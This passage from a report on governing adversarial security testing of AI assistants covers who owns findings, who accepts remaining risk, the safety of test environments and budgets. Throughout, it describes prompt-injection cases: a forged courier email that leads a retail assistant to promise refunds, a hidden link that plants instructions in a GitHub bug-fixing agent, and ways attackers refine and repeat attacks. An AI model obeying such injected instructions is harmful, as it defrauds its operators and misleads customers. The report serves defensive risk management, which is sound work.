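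The drop doesn't depend on July alone, which could have been an unusual month. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives 66% for the previous survey, apparently for all organizations, including those without agents. August's figure on that basis is 47%.

Caution is reasonable because, among August respondents whose organizations test before deployment, 61% had seen an AI feature pass and then fail a customer within the past year. These failures were not necessarily security failures, and a human approver who looked only at the same test results would have passed the features too. Human approval helps when the approver knows something the tests don't show. For example, a customer-service agent who spends half an hour trying to get a refund from the new version may contribute more than a director who only signs the approval form.

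### When managers want the test to pass

Formal authority doesn't help much if testers are afraid to use it. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Ren and colleagues' 17 interviews in China. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. The main round had 15 participants, so apparently none of them described an earlier start. By that stage, a serious finding threatens a launch date that other people have already planned around.

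Three of the examples of pressure come from the same outsourced tester. He was warned at the beginning not to be too harsh on the defenders, and on the fifth day his boss hinted that they should win. He also described the project with six junior testers and seventeen senior defenders.

In the weather-software test, managers were pleased at first when the testers made the system produce entertaining reports of invented disasters, because they thought the reports might attract attention on social media. Later they became furious and ordered a halt. The testers had found a flaw in the architecture that the defending team could not fix, so the finding embarrassed everyone and nobody could act on it.

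An engineer at an e-commerce company described more deliberate resistance. She said her company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety but was content to be the second least, because regulators would probably go after someone else. A release gate wouldn't change much there, since the same managers would set its thresholds.

Eleven of the 15 participants didn't rely on the existing automated tools, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. Testers who don't trust a tool will struggle to defend its results against a product director's objections. Tools have improved since the study appeared in November 2025, but distrust remains. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*, reports similar doubts about using AI tools to scan for vulnerabilities, a related but different job.

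The study can't show how common any of this is. Five of the 17 participants were university researchers, who usually have no launch to stop, and others joined because earlier participants recommended them. Ren and colleagues also selected people with experience of harmful AI-generated content, and excluded two who tested AI in textile factories because their work didn't concern harm to users. Most of the evidence is therefore about offensive, false or banned content. Refund fraud costs money, which might make it harder for managers to dismiss, but there is no obvious reason to expect the pressure of a launch date to be weaker in a shop.

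The retailer can make hints less effective by having the test system send every result to the product manager and the CISO at the same time. A manager who wants to stop a test early should have to give the reason in writing.

### Following a finding to its fix

In several of the organizations that Ren and colleagues studied, the people who attacked a system also proposed the repairs. That is useful, because the attacker knows exactly what worked, but the repair itself usually belongs to someone else. If the forged courier email gets a refund out of the retailer's assistant, four parties could do something about it:

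| Fix | Who makes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the refund tool from paying without a warehouse record | Product team | The assistant can still promise a refund |
| Switch to a model version that resists the email | ML team | Other wordings may work, and the whole suite has to run again |
| Raise an alert when a refund has no matching return | Security team | The first few frauds succeed |
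| Retrain the model to ignore such instructions | Supplier | The retailer has to wait, perhaps indefinitely |

The retailer should start with the first fix because it stops the loss whatever the model does. The security team's alert is a sensible stopgap if the product team needs a week to change the tool. A bank that trains its own fraud detector could ask its ML team to retrain the model, but the retailer would have to ask its supplier.

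Suppliers also have backlogs. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty program as flaws were being found faster than software maintainers could fix them. A large model supplier has more staff than most maintainers, but one retailer's odd email is unlikely to be its top priority.

After the product team changes the refund tool, the false promise is still there. The tool now works correctly, so the product team sends the finding to the ML team. The ML team says it can't retrain a model it doesn't own and reports the problem to the supplier. The supplier answers that its customers are responsible for how they use the model. The security team sees no break-in or loss, so it doesn't treat the finding as an incident. Each response is reasonable, but the finding stays open until a customer cites the promise in a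 dispute.

To prevent this, the retailer can give every finding an owner who stays responsible for it until the original attack no longer works. A team could decline to make a repair but couldn't close the finding. The head of customer service would own the finding about the false promise, and could have the product team replace the assistant's own wording about refunds with a fixed message that depends on the payment record. None of the four parties was likely to suggest this fix, because each was looking only for a fault in its own part.

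Teams also drop findings that nobody can reproduce. In a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they hadn't verified (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*). This is a particular risk with AI systems, because an engineer who tries an intermittent attack only a few times may see only refusals. The tester should therefore record how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and the engineer should make at least as many attempts before closing the finding.

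### Faster fixes and a growing backlog

HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* shows that the average time to resolve a critical finding fell by 61% in two years, and the average for all findings fell from 135 days to 62. But the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%, and 70% of the 111 security leaders surveyed said that validated findings arrive faster than their teams can fix them.

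The average time to fix covers only resolved findings, so it can improve while more of the difficult ones go unfixed. Suppose a team receives ten findings a month. It used to fix nine of them in about 60 days each, but now it fixes the six easiest in ten days each and leaves the other four. Its average has improved by more than 80%, but its backlog is growing four times as fast.

HackerOne's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* suggests that something like this happened on its platform. Over twelve months, the average repair time fell by about 80%, but monthly repairs fell by about 46% while submissions rose by 76%. That is about 69% fewer repairs per submission. Some submissions are invalid, so the decline per real flaw may be smaller. More customers or more active researchers could also account for part of the growing backlog.

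The age of open flaws can mislead in the other direction, making a company look slower at fixing them than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 companies were more than 90 days old. Those companies could still be fixing most flaws quickly. If a company finds 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 of them within a week and never fixes the other ten, about 87% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old after three years. A manager who wants to know whether fixes are keeping up with findings should count how many findings open and close each month, and look at the oldest open ones individually.

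These figures cover all kinds of software flaws, so they don't show how quickly companies repair AI systems. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells help with finding and fixing flaws. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities on its platform rose by 222% in two years, so the people who fix them probably have more work.

HackerOne also asked who is blamed when AI makes a wrong security decision. In 39% of organizations it is the CISO, while only 10% have a formal framework for who owns the decision. One example of AI making security decisions is a language model that reviews findings and closes those it classifies as harmless. If the retailer uses one, it should name the person who is accountable for findings closed by mistake.

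### Who keeps the test environment safe

Security tests can cause damage. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. A retailer's tests are less dramatic, but if a test copy of the assistant still holds the live payment key, it will pay out real money when an attack succeeds. If the test copy shares a database with the live assistant, the live assistant may read an injection that a tester planted in a delivery note.

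The security team should own the safety of the test environment no matter which team runs the attacks, and the CISO should be accountable for it. The security team already controls the network and access keys, and it has no launch that depends on the results. The product team would build the test copy, with invented customers and a refund tool that records payments without making them. Before each run, a named security engineer would check that the copy can't reach the internet or any live system, except for the connection to the model supplier. The same engineer could stop any run at any time, including one by an outside testing company.

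These limits are needed even if the model is told that it is in a simulation, because a request to a real server has the same effect either way. They matter even more when another AI system carries out the attacks, since it may try things that no tester planned. Companies seem aware of the danger. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports that data privacy and the safety of live systems were the main worries about AI-run penetration tests in a survey of 500 leaders by Intruder, a security company.

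A sealed copy may differ from the system that customers use, so the retailer will sometimes need to test the live assistant, for instance to see whether the supplier has changed the model. It can do this with a test customer account that has an order for a one-dollar item and a one-dollar refund limit. The security engineer should approve these tests separately and tell the customer-service staff when they will run, so that staff don't mistake them for fraud.

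## Who accepts the risk that remains

Some findings stay open after every team has done what it reasonably can. Suppose the retailer's refund tool no longer pays without a warehouse record, but the forged courier email still sometimes gets the assistant to promise a refund in writing. The product team plans to replace the assistant's wording with fixed messages, which will take three months. Until then, someone has to decide whether the retailer should stop the assistant from discussing refunds or accept some false promises, and be accountable for that decision.

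### Why the tester shouldn't decide

The security engineer who found the flaw understands it best, but if she decided whether to accept the risk, she would suffer from only one kind of mistake. If she accepts it and fraudsters find the flaw, people will blame her. If she refuses, the customer-service staff have to answer thousands of extra messages and she loses nothing. Anyone in her position would be tempted to refuse almost everything.

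Accepting risks could also make her a worse tester. Once she has accepted a failure rate of 1.5%, a later test that finds 5% would make her look careless, so she has a reason to test less thoroughly.

The usual candidate to accept the remaining risk is the executive who gains from the product and can pay for its failures. At the retailer, this is the head of customer service. The assistant saves his department money, and he has a budget for honoring false promises. But he will weigh the savings fairly against the losses only if the losses come out of that budget. If the finance department writes off refund fraud in a company-wide account, he will probably accept too much risk, because his department keeps the savings without paying for the fraud.

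He also shouldn't accept risks that fall mainly on other people. A leak of home addresses would harm customers, who have no say in the decision. The CISO can exempt a release with such a flaw for a few days, but the executive above both of them should decide whether to leave it open for longer. The CISO manages the engineer who tested the assistant, so accepting the risk would give the CISO the same conflict she would have.

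### How existing frameworks define the role

The most detailed definition of who accepts the remaining risk is in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which the US standards agency NIST wrote for the federal government. Under the framework, only an authorizing official can accept the risk. This is a senior official or executive who formally takes responsibility for operating a system, and who typically oversees its budget or is responsible for the work it supports. Authorizing officials can have a representative prepare the decision, but they must make and sign it themselves.

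Separate control assessors test the safeguards, judge how serious the weaknesses are and recommend fixes. The authorizing official decides how independent the assessors must be, within the limits of law and policy. A company copying this arrangement might want someone other than its authorizing official to make that decision, since an executive keen to launch could choose a friendly assessor.

NIST also warns against conflicts of interest when one person has several roles. For example, an authorizing official can't also be the system's owner, who runs it from day to day, according to revolveruk30's *800-137*, notes on the framework. At the retailer, that would rule out the product manager.

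ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, uses the term "risk owner". *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, a guide by the consultancy High Table, explains that risk owners approve the plan for dealing with a risk and accept what remains. The organization assesses the risk again once the new safeguards are in place, because safeguards often work less well than people hope. If the head of customer service accepted the risk based on a filter that the product team hasn't built yet, he would be guessing how much risk will remain.

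The Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) *Three Lines Model* separates the people who own a risk from those who check on them. CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* summarizes the current version. Managers in the first line own and manage risks as part of their daily work. Specialists in the second line advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, give independent assurance without taking over management's job.

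For the refund assistant, the head of customer service and the product team are in the first line, while the CISO and the security engineer are in the second. The CISO also runs the company's network defenses and is in the first line for those. The retailer may have no internal auditors, and the IIA accepts that not every organization needs them. If the retailer does have internal auditors and asks them to run the test attacks, they could end up auditing their own work. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* calls for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on a second-line duty like this.

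### Who questions the risk owner

An executive can still sign off on a risk without scrutinizing it. The risk should first go through what US bank regulators call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes. These reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get something changed.

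The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the older guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2026. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so even a bank couldn't apply it directly to a refund assistant. But the three requirements are sensible for any system that can lose money.

The retailer's security engineer has the expertise and some of the independence, but probably not the standing. If she tells the head of customer service that his loss estimate is too low, he can sign anyway. The CISO should therefore present the objection and, if the head of customer service ignores it, take it to the executive above them both.

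Consultants at Deloitte recommend naming three people for each significant use of AI: a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. At the retailer, these could be the head of customer service, the product manager and the CISO. They want the CISO to help define controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome".

Many CISOs may already be blamed by default. In the HackerOne survey mentioned earlier, 39% of respondents said the CISO is blamed when AI makes a wrong security decision, and 10% said their organization has a formal framework for who owns those decisions, but these are only about 43 and 11 of 111 people. The question was about AI used for security, not about testing AI, so it doesn't show who gets blamed when a tested assistant makes false promises. All the respondents were security leaders, and some may have been predicting what would happen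 to them. Still, a CISO who expects to be blamed for other people's decisions has a good reason to want those decisions in writing.

### What an acceptance record contains

For the false promises, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A forged courier email can get the assistant to promise a refund for goods the customer has kept |
| Measured attack success | 6 of 400 attacks (1.5%), with the model version and prompt in use on March 1 |
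| Estimated loss | $3,000 a month, assuming 1,000 attacks a month and $200 for each success |
| Safeguards | The refund tool requires a warehouse record, and an employee reviews every claim based on a promise |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Challenged by | The CISO, with any objections attached |
| Expiry date | May 31 |
| Events that reopen it | A new model version; a change to the prompt, tools or refund rules; a new attack method; 25 paid claims in a month; a new head of customer service |

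NIST includes the last event, a change of authorizing official, among its triggers. The new official reviews the existing decision and signs a new one if the risk is acceptable. Without this review, a new head of customer service could be responsible for false promises he has never heard of.

NIST allows organizations to drop the expiry date if their monitoring is good enough. The retailer should keep it, so that someone has to look at the flaw again even if nothing seems to have happened. If nobody renews the acceptance by May 31, the assistant should stop discussing refunds and pass those customers to employees. Renewal should require a new test. After a second renewal, the decision could move up to the next executive, since by then the three-month fix is six months late.

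### Estimating the loss

The estimate of $3,000 comes from multiplying the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.015 \times 200 = 3{,}000.$$

Six successes aren't many, so the true rate could easily be higher or lower than 1.5%. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

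where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of attacks and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.015$ and $n = 400$, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%. The expected loss is then between about $1,400 and $6,500 a month.

This range covers only luck in the tests, and real months will also vary. Even if the rate is exactly 1.5%, 1,000 attacks could easily produce 8 to 23 successes, which would cost $1,600 to $4,600. The trigger in the record is therefore 25 paid claims. The chance of at least 25 claims in a month is only about 1% if the estimate is right, but about 90% if the true rate is 3.2%.

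The other two numbers are assumptions. The retailer can check the $200 against its order values and past disputes. The number of people who will attack is much harder to estimate, because a fraudster with a forged email looks a lot like a customer with a real one. If there are 5,000 attacks a month, the expected loss is $15,000, far outside the calculated range. The head of customer service should see this before he signs, because he may not realize that the calculated range depends on a guess.

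### How real attackers can break the estimate

The 1.5% is an average, and fraudsters can reuse whichever attack works best. Suppose the 400 attacks were 20 versions of the forged email, each run 20 times, and one version produced all six successes. That version would have a 30% success rate. If fraudsters found it and used only that version, 1,000 attacks a month would cost the retailer $60,000. The record should therefore give the success rate of the most successful version as well as the average.

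Fraudsters can also keep trying. At a 1.5% success rate, an attack takes about 67 attempts on average to succeed. Repeated attempts at a $200 refund are profitable if each costs less than about $3, and a script can send a message for much less. If 1,000 fraudsters a month each try up to 50 times and stop when they succeed, about 53% will get a refund promise, costing the retailer $106,000. The retailer would probably notice tens of thousands of extra chats, but limiting how many refund conversations each account can start would be better.

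Some attackers can practice where the victim won't see them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary AI agents. One agent proposed fixes for bugs reported in software projects on GitHub. It was publicly available, so an attacker could try out malicious bug reports on their own project, and it posted detailed feedback when an attack failed. The attacker might then need only one attempt on someone else's project.

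A fraudster could practice on the refund assistant by buying a $5 phone case and trying to get a refund promised for it. Failed attempts on such cheap orders might not worry anyone, so a later promise to refund a $900 television would seem to come without warning. This would also invalidate the $200 assumption.

A hard limit on losses is more reliable than a better estimate because the retailer doesn't have to know in advance how clever its attackers are. The retailer could set the assistant to stop discussing refunds automatically after the 25th paid claim in a month, until the head of customer service has reviewed the risk. The limit wouldn't be perfect, since some customers would still make claims based on promises they had already received.

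### Why a model update voids the acceptance

Like any test result, the 1.5% applies only to the configuration the retailer tested, and a new model version may be more resistant or less. The acceptance of the risk should therefore expire when the retailer replaces the old version, even if no one has shown that the new one is more dangerous.

Proof would often be hard to get anyway. If 14 of the 400 attacks succeed after an update, up from six, the difference could be due to chance. But the estimated loss is now $7,000 a month, and the head of customer service has to decide whether to accept that.

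When the retailer chooses the date of an update, it can test the new version and sign a new record before customers see it. But sometimes a supplier retires the old version before the retailer finishes testing. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Similarly, the retailer could let the new version answer questions about deliveries for a few days while employees handle all refund requests.

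Unannounced changes are harder to handle, because the acceptance may be void without anyone knowing. NIST notes that changes by external providers can be difficult to detect. Running 20 of the attacks every week would almost certainly catch a jump to 30%, but would probably miss a rise from 1.5% to 3%. The expiry date at least limits how long a smaller change can go unnoticed.

An old approval can also fail when a company puts a new kind of system on infrastructure it already trusts. The GitHub agent's team assumed that its cloud servers were secure enough because they had hosted other applications, but the risks of those servers had been accepted before the agent ran on them. The earlier applications had fixed functions, while the agent could write and run code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring didn't flag the testers' malicious activity because it came from trusted internal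 services instead of outside addresses.

### How suppliers, builders and customers divide the risk

Companies increasingly have to decide whether to accept risks in systems that other companies built. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders at large organizations, 63% said their reliance on vendors had increased over the past year.

The division depends on what a company buys. The retailer buys access to a model and builds the assistant itself. A small furniture shop might buy a finished assistant from a software company, which in turn uses a supplier's model. Bozdemir, in *The AI Security Playbook*, sets out who should secure what in both situations. Bozdemir works for HackerOne, which sells tests of the customer's part, but the division is reasonable. Applied to these two companies, it looks roughly like this:

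| Part of the system | The retailer's assistant | The furniture shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its basic safeguards | Model supplier | Software company, which relies on its model supplier |
| Prompt and tools | Retailer | Software company |
| Settings for which data and actions the assistant can use | Retailer | Furniture shop |

The table shows who should do the work, but not who loses money when an attack succeeds. Unless a contract or the law provides otherwise, the retailer and the furniture shop must each deal with their own angry customers. The furniture shop is in the weaker position because it must accept a risk that depends on a prompt it may never have seen.

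Eykholt and colleagues show how builders can pass risks on to people who don't know about them. The GitHub agent started work when a project's owner added a tag to a bug report. When the testers asked about security measures, the developers replied that an owner who added the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in a link with no visible text, which the agent would read even though the owner saw an ordinary bug report. The owner had then accepted a risk without seeing the finding, the success rate or any limit on the damage.

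The other system in the IBM tests was a platform on which customers could build their own agents. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. The testers found that data stayed in the platform's storage between sessions, so one customer might be able to read what another had left behind. A supplier can reasonably let customers choose their agents' tools, but it has to keep customers' data separate itself, because they can't fix this kind of flaw by building safer agents.

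Experts seem to want suppliers to take on more responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks, they rated how responsible different groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The experts rated users of AI as moderately responsible at most.

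The retailer can't use this to argue that false refund promises are mainly its supplier's problem. One reason is that the survey would count it as a deployer rather than a user. The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines users as those who rely on AI systems without significantly modifying them, and deployers as organizations that put AI into their products or services.

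The survey also covered much larger harms. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers have to act because deployers would be too late, or work on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe, such as those from AI-assisted weapons. For refunds, the retailer is better placed to act than the supplier, which doesn't know the retailer's refund rules. The retailer can prevent false promises by using fixed messages.

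Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design, though it did not influence the analysis or reporting. A large bank might well prefer that the companies that sell it AI bear the responsibility.

The experts also judged that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI risks but not the most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues connect this to moral hazard, in which people take too many risks because others bear the losses. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale when a head of customer service accepts a fraud risk and the losses come out of the finance department's account.

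### What a buyer can test and demand

A buyer can learn a lot without seeing inside the model. The IBM testers had access to the GitHub agent's code, but said this only made their work faster and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from the outside. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should try to understand the models they buy and monitor how well the results match actual outcomes, even if the vendor withholds code, data or methods.

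The retailer can therefore run its 400 attacks against the assembled assistant, and the furniture shop can do the same with the one it bought. The shop should get written permission first, because it would be attacking another company's servers. It should also ask for a separate copy to test on, as the IBM testers had for the GitHub agent. If the software company refuses both, the shop has to decide whether to accept the risk without having measured how often attacks succeed. In that case, it should probably not connect the assistant to any system that can pay out money.

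A buyer can't test how the supplier trained the model or who at the supplier can change it, so it has to rely on the supplier's own checks for this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that independent assessors examine a provider at least once a year and after significant changes, with adversarial testing where it applies. Each assessment should cover the components, processes and data the provider is responsible for. Every finding should have a named person or team to fix it, and a follow-up assessment should check that the fix works.

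This would be a good basis for a buyer's questions, but it has two gaps. A yearly assessment is weak evidence about a model that changes every few weeks, so the buyer needs to know what the supplier counts as a significant change. Separate assessments can also miss flaws in how the parts work together, since neither the model supplier's assessor nor the software company's has necessarily tested the assembled assistant with a forged courier email.

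The guidelines recommend sharing findings with relevant stakeholders, and give senior management and compliance teams as examples. A buyer who wants to see them should put that in the contract, along with:

- advance notice of model changes, and the right to stay on the old version for long enough to test the new one;
- the date and scope of the latest independent assessment, and a list of serious findings that are still open;
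- logs of what the assistant read and did, so that the buyer can investigate a false promise;
- a contact who accepts reports of prompt injection and has to answer within a set time.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors differ significantly in whether and how they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities. A buyer could report a working attack and hear from the vendor that it doesn't count as a security flaw.

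A small furniture shop won't get all of this from a large software company and may get none of it. It can still choose a different product or limit what the assistant is allowed to do. If the shop goes ahead anyway, its owner should write down which requests the company refused, because those gaps are part of the risk the owner is accepting.

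## Budgets, staff and outside testers

Testing a system after every change is a monthly expense, mostly for people's time. The amount depends heavily on how often the system changes, and the people who approve budgets rarely know how often it does.

### How many people the work takes

Suppose a company runs twelve AI systems, and each changes twice a month in a way that could affect security. Someone spends three hours reviewing the test results for each change, and 16 hours a month per system writing and revising tests. These numbers are illustrative. For $N$ systems with $c$ changes a month, $r$ hours of review per change and $w$ hours of test writing, the work comes to

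$$N(cr + w) = 12 \times (2 \times 3 + 16) = 264\ \text{hours a month}.$$

That is about two full-time people, if each has 130 productive hours a month after holidays, meetings and training. If each system changes 20 times a month, the total is 912 hours, or about seven people.

Test writing takes 192 hours in both cases, while review grows from 72 hours to 720. A company whose systems change daily should therefore try to speed up review first. If better tools cut review to half an hour per change, the total would fall from 912 hours to 312, and the company would need between two and three people instead of seven.

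The three hours of review is also the weakest assumption. In the earlier example, the judge model flagged 585 responses from 10,000 automated attacks, which would take almost 20 hours to read at two minutes each. The estimate holds only if the company runs a small, well-chosen set of cases on each change and saves large runs for special occasions. It excludes the time product engineers spend on fixes.

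Under the same assumptions, the retailer's one assistant would take 22 hours of work a month, a sixth of one person's time. That is too little to justify a hire, so the security engineer would do it alongside her other work. It will probably be the first thing she drops when someone breaks into the company's network.

Figures from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of how companies secure software, suggest that a request for two testers would look large to a CISO. The fifteenth edition, from Synopsys, covers 121 organizations with 11,100 security professionals, 270,000 developers and roughly 96,000 applications. That is one security professional for every 24 developers, or for every eight or nine applications, to do all the security work. The estimate above requires one person for every six systems for adversarial testing alone. The comparison is rough,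 though, because many of the BSIMM applications are probably small and rarely change.

The count of security professionals may also be too high. Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) reports an average software security group of 13 people, with one member for every 73 developers. The later figures work out to 92 people per organization, so they probably include staff outside the core group. The newest edition, Black Duck (2026), reports 223,700 developers for about 91,200 applications, or about 2.5 per application. At that rate, twelve applications would have around 30 developers, who would get less than half of one security person at the 2019 ratio.

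### Who pays for each test

If the CISO pays for testing from a central security budget, testing doesn't depend on what a product earns. The CISO can test an unprofitable chatbot that handles medical questions before a profitable one that recommends shoes. But product teams treat tests as free, and each new assistant adds work without adding money to the testing budget. If two people test twelve systems and the company launches a thirteenth, they have less time for each. The CISO will probably also put testing for leaks of customer data ahead of testing for false refund promises, because another department pays for those promises.

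Charging each product for its testing makes the budget grow with the work, but it also gives product teams a reason to test less. At $100 an hour, a three-hour review costs $300, so a team that makes 20 changes a month pays $6,000. The team can cut the bill to $600 by bundling the changes into two releases, but when a test fails, an engineer has to find out which of ten changes caused it. A flat monthly charge avoids this because skipping a test saves the team no money. The charge should depend on what the system can do, since a small product with a refund tool can lose more money than a large one that only answers questions.

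A shared platform budget pays for tools that every product team can use, such as the test environment and the model that scores responses. An extra run then costs a product team almost nothing, so engineers have little reason to skip it. However, the platform team will mostly pay for what all the products need. Every assistant gets tested against well-known jailbreaks, but no one funds the afternoon of work needed to turn the retailer's $50 rule into a test.

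A retailer with several assistants could combine the three. The platform budget would cover the tools, and a flat charge to each product would cover writing and reviewing that product's tests. The CISO would keep a small reserve to test anything that looks dangerous, without having to ask the product team for money first.

### Why the money stops at launch

Companies often build an AI system as a project, with a fixed sum and an end date. Suppose the retailer approves $400,000 to build the refund assistant, including $20,000 for a security review. At launch the project closes, its engineers move to other work, and the finance department stops paying its invoices. Four months later, the supplier retires the model version, and the assistant needs a new round of tests. The money now has to come from the customer-service department's running budget, which has a line for model fees but none for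 security testing. The head of customer service would have to give something up to pay for the tests, and as far as he can see the assistant works fine.

A launch review is also easier to justify in a budget than continuous testing, because it produces a report and a decision depends on it. A month of tests that find nothing gives a team little evidence to justify the spending.

Yet a year of testing can cost more than the review did. At $100 an hour, 22 hours a month comes to $26,400 a year. The retailer should include this cost in the business case, while it can still decide that the assistant isn't worth building. In *Cyderes CEO* (Alspach, 2026), Chris Schueler, chief executive of the managed security company Cyderes, suggests setting aside part of every major AI investment for security controls, though he says he hasn't yet seen anyone do this. The retailer would have to renew the set-aside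 every year, or it would run out as the launch money did.

Testing may not pay for itself by preventing ordinary losses alone. The false promises in the acceptance record cost an estimated $3,000 a month and testing costs $2,200 a month, so it would have to prevent almost three-quarters of them to break even. The better argument for testing is that it might catch a more expensive problem, such as the version of the forged email that worked 30% of the time and could cost $60,000 a month.

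Stephens, writing for HackerOne, reports that each additional AI system is associated with roughly $300,000 in extra risk, which would come to $3.6 million for twelve systems. This figure is weak support for a CISO's budget request, because organizations with more AI systems are often larger and have more to lose anyway. It also doesn't measure how much of the risk testing would remove.

### What the budget surveys measured

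HiddenLayer, which sells AI security software, reports that 91% of organizations added AI security budgets for 2025, but more than 40% allocated less than 10% of their budget to AI security. HiddenLayer takes this as a sign that investment doesn't match the risk, but the right share depends on the company. Ten percent would be a lot for a company with three chatbots and a thousand ordinary applications. The large companies in Pentera's survey spent an average of $2.48 million a year on cybersecurity, excluding salaries, so less than 10% could still be $240,000 a year.

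Only 1% of Pentera's respondents had a separate budget line for AI security. Another 78% paid for it out of broader security budgets, and 21% expected to add a separate line within a year. This is consistent with HiddenLayer's 91% if most of its respondents also counted money in broader budgets.

In September 2026 Schueler said he had spent three months asking every CISO he spoke to what budget they had received to secure AI, and none had received anything extra. That is hard to reconcile with Pentera's December 2025 survey, in which all but one of 300 executives said securing AI was increasing their cybersecurity spending for 2026. The CISOs had a reason to understate their budgets to Schueler, who runs a security company, but some of the planned increases may also never have arrived.

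Other surveys show a similar difference between plans and results. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (CFOtech US, 2026) reports that 95% of 750 IT decision-makers planned to increase security budgets in 2026, according to a survey commissioned by Exabeam, a security software company. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that later that year, the research firm IANS found that 55% of 500 US security executives had kept budgets flat or cut them. The surveys reached different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. A security chief quoted in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) thinks more money could arrive once executives have a clearer idea of what they want from AI.

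*Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, draws on a survey of 302 CISOs run with the expert network GLG in March 2026. It reports that cybersecurity spending grew by 12% in 2025, when respondents had expected 7%. IANS put growth that year at only 4%. About half of BCG's respondents (49%) think that AI adoption will keep pushing spending up for a year or two before growth returns to normal.

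BCG also asked how companies secure their AI systems and agents, but only 70 people answered. Fewer than 20% of them, or at most 13 people, used prompt injection detection. The ten measures in the results don't include adversarial testing.

### Securing AI and using AI for security

BCG separates three kinds of spending: securing AI, using AI for security, and defending against attackers who use AI. Rerunning the forged courier email against the retailer's assistant falls under the first. Buying a model that sorts the security team's alerts falls under the second, and does nothing to stop false refund promises.

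Many surveys mix spending on AI for security with spending on securing AI. In the IANS survey, 69% of executives named AI as a priority for new spending. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) lists automated security operations and better identity management as two areas for that spending. Automating security operations is a use of AI for security, but identity management could belong to either category, since AI agents also need credentials.

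Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, reports that buyers at big companies plan to spend much more on monitoring employees' use of AI and on models that detect vulnerabilities. A company could double its spending on both without ever running a test attack on its own AI assistant.

*The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), from the venture capital firm a16z, surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The seven initiatives they chose most often for 2027 all involve AI, but the survey lists automated security operations separately from securing a company's own AI systems. Automated security operations got the most first-place votes, while some teams put securing their own AI systems first.

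### Whether companies have the skills

When Pentera asked for the two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% of respondents chose a lack of expertise and 17% chose a limited budget. Pentera concludes that the main problems aren't about money, but companies can pay to hire or train experts, so some of the 50% may be describing a budget problem. In the same survey, 64% expected securing AI to bring them more money but not more staff. Another 35% expected more staff, either with or without more money, though Pentera's text and chart disagree on the split.

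IANS found that software had grown from 29% to 35% of security budgets in a year, two percentage points less than staff pay. Software can speed up the review of test results, but someone still has to supply the retailer's refund rules.

In a survey of more than 1,300 technology professionals by O'Reilly (2024), a publisher that sells technical training, 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly around threats like prompt injection. In O'Reilly's September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals, only 11% were worried about prompt injection, according to Markovic (2026) in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. Mike Loukides, an O'Reilly executive, considers that number low. Low concern may be reasonable for someone whose chatbot can't take any actions, but people who don't worry about prompt injection are unlikely to ask for training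 in it. In *The State of AI Security*, Loukides (2026) argues that defenders will need new policies, budgets and ways of thinking as well as AI tools.

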